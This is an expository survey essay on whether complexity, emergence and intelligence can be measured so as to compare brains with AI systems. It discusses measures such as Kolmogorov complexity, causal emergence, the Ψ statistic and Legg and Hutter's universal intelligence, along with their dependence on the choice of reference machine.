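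Agreement is still possible despite these choices. The speed of a train also depends on the observer, so physicists state what they measure it against. Standish likewise holds that two observers can agree on a system's complexity if they interpret the system in the same way. He calls a value for complexity meaningless when their interpretations differ.

Researchers cannot calculate several of the measures, which limits their usefulness but explains little of the disagreement. Mathematicians agree on the definition of Kolmogorov complexity even though no program can calculate it for every string. Researchers can estimate both entropy rate and statistical complexity from data, yet the two can rank the same strings in opposite orders. Standish describes his own measure of network complexity, which can be calculated in practice but is highest for a network in which everything is connected. A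 modified version comes closer to intuition, but nobody knows an efficient way to calculate it.

Deciding what to calculate can be harder. Chu considers how to find the Kolmogorov complexity of an organism. One could compress a complete description of the organism, but biologists almost never have one. One could compress its genome instead, but biologists disagree about how closely a genome resembles a program. The two methods would give different answers, and neither is clearly right.

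Chu finds similar problems with physical complexity, a measure proposed by Christoph Adami. It is meant to capture how much information organisms have about their environment, and Adami estimates it from the similarity of genomes across a population. Longer genomes can reach higher values, so comparisons between species need a correction for length. But dividing by length would tend to lower the scores of species with a lot of non-coding DNA, which varies more between individuals. The measure also can't be applied to a jumbo jet, which has no genome. Chu imagines a bacterium and an evolving program in Adami's Avida software reaching the same maximum score. It is unclear whether they would then be equally complex. The same doubt would arise if a brain and an AI system received equal scores.

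The most convincing explanation is that no law of nature yet uses complexity as a variable. Chu supports this indirectly by comparing complexity with entropy. If Q is an amount of heat and T is a temperature, anyone can define and measure r = Q²T^(1/2), but it is unlikely to reveal anything useful. Physicists care about S = Q/T because it belongs to thermodynamics, whose laws connect it to much else. A physicist who used r in place of S would make false predictions, whereas a researcher who chooses an unsuitable measure of complexity usually makes no prediction that could fail.

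Entropy also shows that a law can resolve problems caused by an observer's choices. Standish notes that the entropy of an ideal gas grows without limit as an observer divides its possible states more finely. This matters little in practice, because the second law of thermodynamics is about changes in entropy, and a finer division adds the same amount to the entropy before and after a change.

Computer scientists have an accepted taxonomy for one kind of complexity, the difficulty of computational problems. They sort problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. For a problem in the class P, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². For harder problems it may grow like 2ⁿ. When n is 50, n² is 2,500 steps and 2ⁿ is more than a quadrillion. Using a faster computer, or an ordinary computer of another design, changes the running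 time but does not move a problem out of P. Many theorems also involve P. But the taxonomy classifies only problems and does not rank the brains or programs that try to solve them.

This disagreement may partly explain why no law has been found, since it is hard to discover a law about a quantity that researchers measure in dozens of incompatible ways. Thermometry overcame a similar difficulty because better instruments and better theory supported each other. Early thermometers ranked objects from cold to hot in roughly the same order, but measures of complexity lack even that rough agreement.

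### What should researchers do about it?

Chu proposes that researchers stop trying to define complexity formally, at least for now. Chu argues that a good measure needs a procedure clear enough for a competent observer to tell whether someone has applied it correctly, and that it must also capture what complexity is. Most proposed measures fail the first criterion, but Chu considers the second the real obstacle. Biologists can test a definition of life against organisms that everyone agrees are alive. Complexity has no agreed cases beyond trivial ones, such as a cat being more complex than a screwdriver. Any other test would have to assume an idea of what complexity is, and that idea would need its own test, and so on without end.

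This argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to temperature. Regnault could not compare his thermometers with the true temperature, but he could reject any type whose thermometers gave different readings under the same conditions. Later physicists could also ask whether a temperature scale made their laws simpler and more accurate. A measure of complexity could gain acceptance in the same way, by predicting other things well. Chu mentions in a footnote that a poorly understood number might correlate with events of practical importance. Chu sets this possibility aside as irrelevant to the discussion, but it is the most relevant case for a forecaster.

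In the meantime, Chu recommends studying well-defined properties related to complexity, without claiming that any of them is complexity. Examples include the number of functional parts in an organism, how deeply those parts are nested, and how many kinds of protein the organism has. Chu hopes this work will eventually produce a consensus but acknowledges that it might not.

Lloyd was more optimistic in 2001, comparing the field to the study of electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell, when physicists had not yet recognised several quantities as aspects of one electromagnetic field. He argued that researchers in different fields were asking the same few questions, so their measures were largely variations on a few themes. Chu, by contrast, finds a "deep conceptual incompatibility" between notions of complexity.

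Lloyd and Chu disagree partly because they surveyed different ideas. Most of Lloyd's list would fall into one of Chu's families, the measures based on information. Chu also includes the biologist Robert Rosen, for whom a system is complex only if no finite formal model captures all of its aspects. By that definition, no computer simulation can be complex. Chu's survey also covers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who locate complexity in how science and its products affect the rest of the world, as nuclear fission did. Neither idea seems to be a variation on entropy. Lloyd's claim is therefore plausible for measures based on information, but not for every use of the word "complexity".

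Shalizi and the physicist Rolf Landauer were sceptical of most of the measures. Standish thinks it is a mistake to despair, because complexity can have a clear meaning within a given application. In the interview, Lloyd similarly advises using whichever measure works for the purpose.

Murray Gell-Mann wrote in 1995 that no single measure would capture all our intuitions about complexity. Wiesner and Ladyman build on this by measuring each feature of complexity separately, with a tool suited to it. For diversity, ecologists use 2^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the species in a habitat. If one species makes up half of the animals and two others a quarter each, H is 1.5 bits and 2^H is about 2.8, so the habitat is as diverse as one with about 2.8 equally common species. This is more informative than a score for overall complexity. Some features, such as feedback, have no direct measure.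 Researchers detect feedback by checking whether a model that includes it reproduces the observed behaviour, such as cycles in the numbers of foxes and rabbits.

Using several measures is the best way to describe a system, but it does not settle how to rank two systems. Suppose that system A scores 8 for nestedness and 2 for memory, while B scores 4 and 5. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. If memory counts double, B has the higher average, about 4.7 to 4. A forecaster who wants to know when one system will overtake another must choose the weights, because a list of features does not include them.

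### Classifications made for intelligent systems

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to classify intelligent machines. In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on how to measure the intelligence of autonomous systems. NIST's paper on the workshop's goals, *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, proposes a "Vector of Intelligence", a list of numbers that together describe a system. Its example has 25 entries, including how far back the system's memory reaches, how many objects it can store, how far ahead it plans and how quickly it responds.

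The vector can rank two machines on any one entry, but it ranks them overall only if one is at least as good on every entry. A robot that plans a minute ahead and takes two seconds to react is neither above nor below one that plans ten seconds ahead and reacts in a tenth of a second. For some entries, a higher number is not always better. According to the paper, too many links between stored objects can slow a system down, so the vector includes an entry for the ability to choose the best number of links. Other entries, such as the number of variables in the problem, describe the task rather than the machine.

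The paper also separates intelligence from performance and proposes a second vector for performance. A simple thermostat may keep a room at the right temperature more reliably than an intelligent controller that starts adjusting the humidity without being asked. One contributor suggested giving machines the same benchmark problems and ranking as more intelligent the one that solved them faster, with less memory and a less complex program. By that rule, a more complex program counts against a machine. NIST offers the vector only as an example and reports no trial of it on real systems. The contributors had not settled what to measure, and the paper leaves the workshop to consider whether a measure of intelligence can be independent of a system's goals.

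The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a research organisation in Virginia, published a simpler scheme in *Intelligence Complexity*, by Swetnam, Hummel and colleagues, in 2016. It ranks intelligence in four levels, which from lowest to highest are data, information, knowledge and wisdom. The institute presents the levels as a way to measure any intelligent system and as an alternative to the Turing Test, which a machine passes if a human judge mistakes it for a person. But the scheme can't rank systems within the same level, and a machine could move up at most three times, which is too few steps to fit a trend.

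The report also proposes a formula, I = E × C, in a theory that links intelligence to emotion. Multiplication requires numbers with meaningful units, which four ordered levels do not provide. The institute's summary does not mention any validation, such as checking whether independent raters assign systems to the same level or whether the levels predict performance.

In *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2022), Doctor, Task and colleagues classify the environments in which AI systems work. They wanted to predict how much harder it would be for a system to operate in the open world than in the simulator where its developers built it. They divide complexity into two parts. The intrinsic part exists whether or not an AI system is present, and covers everything in the environment, such as objects, other agents, rules and events, as well as the subset that matters for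 the task. The extrinsic part depends on the system and its task, and covers the system's performance, planning and skills.

One of their examples is an underwater robot whose developers tested it in a simulator, where the sensor readings changed only when the surroundings did. In the sea, noise constantly altered the readings, so a robot with the same software would keep finding discrepancies and might get stuck making new plans. The developers solved this by grouping similar readings before the planning software used them. The task had not changed, so a measure of the task alone would have missed the difficulty.

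The scheme could rank environments by their intrinsic complexity. A simulated sea with hundreds of species that move in different ways would rank above one with a single kind of fish that only swims forwards. The scheme would not rank AI systems directly, and its extrinsic part could rank the same two environments differently for different systems. Doctor and colleagues describe their proposal as a path towards a general measure. The closest thing to validation that they cite is a 2014 study of language by Robert Remus and Dominique Ziegelmayer, who calculated four measures of complexity for collections of text, including how rare and how varied the words were. The measures correlated strongly with the performance of a standard text classifier, which did worse on more complex text. This is the kind of link to another variable that Shalizi found missing, but it covers only one type of data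 and one type of program, so it does not show that a single measure would work for both text and a simulated sea.

### What would an accepted taxonomy have to achieve?

An accepted taxonomy would need rules clear enough for two competent people to put the same system in the same class. To help with forecasts of human-level AI, those rules would have to work for both brains and AI systems. A system should also stay in the same class after a harmless change to its description, as a problem in P stays in P when the computer changes.

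The hardest requirement is that the classes predict something that nobody used to define them. The periodic table met this requirement when Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in it to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemists discovered that element, gallium, in 1875, and its values are 69.7 and 5.9. A taxonomy of complexity would meet the same requirement if researchers could classify a new AI system from its structure and correctly predict, before testing it, which tasks it would fail. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster would also need to know how far apart the classes are and how quickly AI systems move between them.

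## Can emergence be measured?

Emergence might be another quantity that brains and AI systems share. Emergent properties are absent from a system's parts, and many writers add that they are unpredictable, irreducible or sudden. McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence* that nobody has established whether a new property must have any of these extra features, so measuring one of them does not necessarily measure emergence.

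### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, but an observer can derive it only by simulation. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a rule based on how many of their neighbours are alive. A pattern of five live cells called the R pentomino changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rule fully determines that number, but people found it by running the simulation.

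David Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the parts and their laws. He considers consciousness the one clear case. It is hard to establish that a property is strongly emergent, because a failure to deduce it may only mean that nobody has found the deduction yet. For example, some philosophers argue that quantum theory cannot yield the shapes of molecules unless chemists assume those shapes at the start, while McKenzie argues that it can yield them without that assumption.

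The two best-known measures of emergence, one by Erik Hoel and colleagues and the other by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, apply to systems whose large-scale state depends entirely on their parts, so neither could detect strong emergence.

### Can the whole be predictable when the parts are not?

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to work through every step. Many processes have shortcuts. In the cellular automaton rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was a 1. If the automaton starts from a single 1, you can use a simple formula to find any later row without computing the rows before it. Row 1,024 has just two 1s, each 1,024 places from the starting cell.

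McKenzie names rule 110 as Wolfram's example of irreducibility. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a formula that could calculate a later row from any starting row, without working through the rows in between, would also provide a shortcut for every program. Computer scientists have proved that no shortcut can speed up all programs by a very large amount.

A system that is unpredictable in detail can still have predictable large-scale variables. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use fluids as an example. A molecular simulation has to track the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. They call fluid dynamics an effective theory, meaning one that predicts large-scale behaviour without referring to the level below.

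Fluid dynamics works partly because random differences between molecules average out. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Random movement in and out changes that number by roughly its square root, or about 160 million, which is less than one part in 100 million. Collisions also pass momentum and energy between molecules without changing the totals, so bulk quantities change much more smoothly than the speed of any single molecule.

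Computationally irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarser scale. In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replaced blocks of cells in automata such as rule 110 with single larger cells. By discarding some of the detail, they obtained simpler automata with predictable behaviour.

Large-scale variables are not always predictable. Engineers can calculate the pressure of water in a pipe, but nobody can predict next month's weather in detail, although the atmosphere is also a fluid. Similarly, someone forecasting AI might extrapolate the average score of a family of models without predicting their answers to individual questions, but only if the average has followed a steady trend.

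### Effective information

In 2013, Hoel, a neuroscientist, and two colleagues proposed a measure of emergence based on cause and effect. A researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and observes which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits by which knowing the current state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | current state)

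The second term is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the current state. Causal emergence occurs when a coarse-grained description, which groups some states together, has more effective information than the detailed one.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to any of those three with equal probability, and in state 4 it stays put. If the researcher sets each state with probability 1/4, each next state also has a probability of 1/4, because 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For someone who knows the current state, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits in states 1 to 3 and zero in state 4, which averages 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

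The researcher can now group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the researcher sets A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the current state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than before the grouping.

The gain depends on how many states the observer distinguishes. In a similar example from Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), seven of eight states form the random group, and the gain is 0.45 bits. If the random group held 999 of 1,000 states, the gain would be 0.99 bits. An observer who divides the random group more finely finds more emergence, although the system's large-scale behaviour is the same.

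Critics object to the assumption that every state is equally likely. If A and B are set equally often instead, states 1, 2 and 3 each have a probability of 1/6 and state 4 has a probability of 1/2. The uncertainty about the next state is then 1.79 bits, and knowing the current state reduces it to 0.79 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the same as for the groups, so the gain disappears. In every such system, groups can't carry more information than the states they contain if the probabilities at the two scales match, so any gain in effective information comes from changing the probabilities.

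In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel accepts that a theory of emergence should not rely on this assumption. He starts from two properties of causes, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the degree that it makes its effect likely, and necessary to the degree that the effect would be unlikely without it. In information theory, these correspond to determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy, which is high when many states lead to the same successor. According to *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), effective information equals log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy), where n is the number of states. Hoel drops log₂ n, the maximum possible information, and keeps determinism − degeneracy, the share of that maximum the system achieves.

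| Description | Probabilities | Information (bits) | Maximum (bits) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4 each | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Four states | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two groups | 1/2 each | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping the states increases the new measure, whatever probabilities the researcher assigns to the four states. Hoel still recommends equal probabilities at each scale. Otherwise, he argues, a researcher studying a light switch and a bulb would have to weight them by the number of atoms in each.

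This answers the objection, but it changes what the measure means. With matched probabilities, the system carries 1 bit at both scales, and its share of the maximum rises only because the maximum is lower for two groups than for four states. Predicting which group comes next is also an easier problem than predicting which state does. Hoel argues that the easier problem can be the right one. Many arrangements of air molecules would make a thermostat read 20°C, so no particular arrangement is necessary for that reading, but the temperature is. That is a good reason to explain the reading by temperature, but it does not show that the whole can do anything its interacting parts could not.

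The two versions can also give different results on whether emergence has occurred. Suppose that eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within the group it starts in. The effective information is 1 bit at both scales, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. Under the 2025 theory there is, because the share rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups.

Both versions require a search for the best grouping, since a bad one can lose information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a survey, gives an example in which one grouping raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) proposes a matrix calculation that estimates the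 available gain without this search. However, the matrix has a row for every state, and a network of 500 on-off units has 2⁵⁰⁰ states.

Researchers can avoid this by treating each node of a network as a single state. McKenzie describes a study by Brennan Klein and colleagues, who applied Hoel's approach to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species. They generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones, which links the measure to multicellularity but not to cognition.

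### Comparing the whole with its parts

In 2020, Rosas and colleagues proposed a measure that works on recorded data, so researchers do not have to set the system's state themselves. They choose a large-scale variable V, such as the centre of a flock, and compare how well V predicts its own future with how well each part predicts it:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Xᵢ is the state of part i, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence in their sense, but a negative value does not rule it out.

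Suppose that two switches flip at random, except that the number that are on always stays even or stays odd. Let V be whether that number is even or odd. Knowing V now removes all uncertainty about V at the next step, so it provides 1 bit of information. Knowing the position of one switch provides no information about V, so Ψ is 1 bit.

Now suppose that ten switches always share the same position, which never changes, and V is that position. V provides 1 bit about its own future, but each switch provides the same bit and the formula subtracts it ten times, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. In large systems, this double-counting can hide real emergence.

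*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds the shared information back in stages, starting with the information that all the parts share. For the ten identical switches, this restores nine bits and brings Ψ to 0, which is correct because the whole adds nothing to the parts.

They tested the method on ten simulated birds. When the birds circled in a rigid mass, the first stage of correction raised the average Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. For a more lifelike flock, it raised the average from 0.63 to 0.78. With all stages of correction applied, the rigid flock scored higher than the lifelike one. Whether emergence peaks between order and randomness therefore depends on how much shared information the researcher adds back, much as the peak in complexity depends on the choice of measure. For real schools of ten fish, the first correction raised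 Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98.

The correction depends on how shared information is defined, and researchers have proposed many definitions. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any one part provides, which can count different information as shared. For example, if two independent switches never change and V records both positions, each switch provides 1 of the 2 bits, and Ψ is correctly 0. But the definition counts 1 bit as shared because each switch provides 1 bit, so the corrected value is 1. Sas and colleagues note that their definition behaves much like the alternatives for variables that follow a bell curve, so the problem may be smaller for flocks than for switches.

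Hoel's more basic objection is that mutual information depends on how varied the data are. In a ring of components that each copy the one before, every component fully determines the next, but if they all start in the same state in every recording, the mutual information is zero. Ψ is therefore better understood as a measure of prediction than of causation. For a forecaster, the practical question is whether Ψ can predict performance.

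### Do these measures predict how well AI systems perform?

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, calculated Ψ for networks of 500 units with fixed connections, which fed into a narrow layer that could learn. The networks had to predict the next value in a series generated by simple equations, such as the Lorenz equations for convection. Rajpal and Goodman trained them on three systems of equations, then tested them on rotated versions of those systems and on three new ones. Networks without the narrow layer learned the training data but failed these tests.

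During training, Ψ fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. The trained networks had lower errors when the narrow layer predicted its own future well. Among networks whose layers did this equally well, errors were lower when individual units predicted that future poorly, as expected under the emergence account. But when the layer's self-prediction was not held equal, networks whose individual units predicted better also had lower errors, so the support for emergence depends on the statistical model. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise without its emergence increasing. They also found that Ψ fell and then rose in brain recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

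In a follow-up, *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) used 20 groups of networks and corrected for information that pairs of units share. Ψ reached its lowest point after about 10 passes through the training data, then rose, with half of the rise complete by about the 40th pass. When they scrambled the order of the target values or took them from an unrelated series, Ψ fell but did not recover. This is good evidence that the rise reflects learning. However, Ψ stayed negative throughout, so none of the results met the criterion for emergence. Correcting for shared information has produced clearly positive values for ten fish but not for 500 units, and large language models have far more units than that.

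Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, tested prediction more directly. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The six tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They used two learning algorithms and two network designs, and ran each combination ten times on each task, which made 240 runs and 50,400 test episodes. Their measure belongs to the same family as Ψ but adds what the whole predicts about its parts' future to what it predicts about its own. To make the calculation feasible, they divided each network's 64 units into two sets and averaged each set.

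Pigozzi and Levin then used the measure from the first fifth of training to predict each agent's final reward. It predicted better than any one of five standard statistics, such as entropy, on all six tasks. It did worse than the five combined on four tasks, equally well on one and better on one. Adding it to the five improved the predictions on three tasks and did not worsen them on the others.

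The measure therefore has some predictive value, but simpler statistics used together usually predict better. The comparison also left out the agents' early reward, the obvious starting point for predicting their final reward. During training, the measure rose as reward improved on five tasks but fell as reward improved in Crafter, the most complex task, so a forecaster would not know which direction to expect on a new task. None of these studies placed humans on the same scale, so they provide no threshold for human-level AI.

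### Are language models emergent?

Krakauer and colleagues judge emergence by several criteria rather than a single number. They argue that an emergent system must, at a minimum, have a shorter, coarse-grained description that still predicts its behaviour. They say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold. The table lists each condition with an example they consider promising but not conclusive.

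| Condition | What it requires | Possible example in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding generic parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | A language model's error fell as it acquired an internal structure for syntax |
| Criticality | The new organisation appears rapidly, as when water freezes | A network's internal encoding changed form at a peak in its error |
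| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work better | A network trained on moves in the board game Othello formed a model of the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small set of building blocks that can encode the data | Some networks developed units that represent abstractions |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help to solve different tasks | Language models continued numerical series without extra training |

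They also distinguish two sources of emergent structure. In a "knowledge-out" system, many simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for instance, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms bond. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the structure comes largely from a complex environment. A language model absorbs this structure from huge amounts of text.

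If training has adjusted every part of a network to produce a result, the result alone does not show that the network has organised itself in a new way. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a program that works only once a programmer has added its final loop, so that its performance jumps although nothing has emerged. They therefore do not accept a sudden gain in a language model's test scores as evidence of emergence without examining the network's internal structure.

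The Othello network shows how difficult that examination can be. Its training data contained only lists of legal moves, yet researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues caution that this may be a large collection of rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Their view of the evidence seems too dismissive, because when the original researchers edited the internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. This supports the claim that the network uses the representation, although it does not show that the representation is compact.

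Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "emergent intelligence" from emergent capability, which is less demanding. Intelligence, in their view, means solving a broad range of problems quickly and with little energy, using a few ideas that are easy to modify, which they sum up as "less is more". A physicist can apply the inverse square law from gravity to electric charge or sound, whereas a calculator, though very capable at arithmetic, cannot notice an analogy between two of its functions or adapt one of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that language models show at best emergent capability, for which the evidence is incomplete, and that emergent intelligence in these models is unproven.

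Monkeys and humans can both learn associations between symbols by trial and error, and similar patterns of activity then form in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. A human can also form the same pattern within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Language models can follow new written instructions without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it remains an open question whether an instruction also reorganises the model's internal activity in a comparable way.

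### Does intelligence have to be efficient?

The best argument for including efficiency is that a machine with unlimited resources would not need intelligence, because it could look up every answer in a table. But 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that handles a wide range of new questions must therefore use some compression.

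This argument requires a system to be efficient enough to cope with new problems, but not as efficient as possible. Two mathematicians might solve the same unfamiliar problems, one with a short argument and the other by quickly checking thousands of cases. The first has a more elegant style, but it would be odd to call the second unintelligent. Krakauer and colleagues accept that some problems may require brute force, and describe compact solutions as the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species". A species with a much larger memory might need them less.

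Efficiency also depends on which uses of energy one counts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses around 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, or nearly 370 times as much. But Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, while a brain uses about 1.7 watt-hours in five minutes of thought. If both give an equally good answer, the machine uses less energy to produce it, even though the human needed far less to learn. Including the energy used in evolution, or dividing the training energy among millions of users, would change the comparison again.

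The efficiency criterion therefore describes one particularly human style of intelligence. The ability to adapt a method to unfamiliar problems belongs more clearly in any definition, because a calculator lacks it however little energy it uses. Forecasters can still track efficiency separately, for example as energy per correct answer or the number of examples needed to learn a skill. Both quantities have equal units and a true zero, which few measures of intelligence have.

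## Can intelligence be defined by the complexity of the problems a system solves?

Many researchers define intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between people's IQ scores and their results on tests of complex problem-solving. In one typical test, people must reach a target revenue in a simulated shop. The word "complex" matters in this definition because mice and some slime moulds can solve mazes, and nobody considers them more intelligent than a human who takes longer to solve one.

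Chen objects that researchers have no universally accepted standard for the complexity of a task. The same task can be complex for one person and simple for another, and people and AI systems can differ even more. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers, for example, is trivial for a computer but laborious for a person. One response is to define a problem's complexity mathematically, independently of who solves it.

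### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that observes and acts. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins were biased, an intelligent agent would notice and change its guesses.

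The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. An intelligent person chooses 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and agents that reason this way score higher under Legg and Hutter's weighting.

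The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment that behaves in an elaborate way but gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Universal intelligence therefore does not mean the ability to solve the most complex problems. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic program that records which actions led to rewards and mostly repeats the best ones would score higher, because it would do fairly well in many environments.

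*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that this favours simple environments too strongly. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to the paper, an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. Each environment above 100 bits has a weight of less than one in 10³⁰, but there are so many of them that their combined weight need not be negligible.

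*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A measure that covers infinitely many environments cannot weight them all equally and still have a finite total, so anyone who gives up Occam's razor needs another reason to count some environments more than others.

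A forecaster could not use Legg and Hutter's definition directly, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. The definition also has no threshold for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but did not know how people would do in more complex ones. They thought some learning algorithms might even score higher than people, because the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

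### How much depends on the reference machine?

Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, the shortest program for environment X has 3 bits and the shortest program for environment Y has 10. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in X and nothing in Y, while agent B does the opposite. A scores 2⁻³ and B scores 2⁻¹⁰, so A appears 128 times as intelligent. The two lengths could swap on a second machine that has a short built-in command for Y but not for X.

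| Reference machine | Length of X (bits) | Length of Y (bits) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 10 | 0.125 | about 0.001 |
| Second | 10 | 3 | about 0.001 | 0.125 |

The agents behave exactly as before, but their ranking has reversed.

For a very long string, changing the reference machine hardly affects Kolmogorov complexity. In universal intelligence, however, complexity is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a difference of 7 bits changes the weight by a factor of 128, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of two agents could depend on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple.

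Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. Most of their results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, calculated with weights from a chosen reference machine. If the measure uses the same machine as AIXI, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ε below stands for any positive number, however small.

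- For any machine used to measure intelligence, there is another machine such that an AIXI built on it scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For any AIXI, there is a machine for measuring intelligence on which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

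The proof of the second result puts nearly all the weight on one environment. In that environment, an agent whose first action is the one AIXI would take gets a reward of 0 forever, while an agent that takes any other first action always gets the maximum reward. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

The other two results use what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. This prior gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI then keeps to that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and never discovers whether departing would really end its rewards.

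Leike and Hutter did not prove that every change of machine reorders agents, and they describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine with a short program. This would not exclude the machine behind the dogmatic prior, which needs only 10 extra bits to do this when ε is 0.001. Researchers could also require a short program in the other direction, but they would still have to choose the standard machine.

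*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) had already argued that the choice matters less than it seems, because it affects predictions only for short sequences, and a predictor can lengthen a short sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. This is a good answer for prediction, where the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but not for agents, which see only the results of the actions they take.

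In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried a practical solution. They chose a very simple reference machine, generated random environments on it and tested several learning programs. The programs ranked in a sensible order, and minor changes to the machine did not change that order. This is good evidence that the measure can be stable for reasonable choices of machine, and nothing Leike and Hutter later proved contradicts it.

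*Intelligence via ultrafilters* instead proposes comparing agents by an election in which each environment is a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. This avoids weights based on program length, but according to the paper, the comparisons are even harder to compute.

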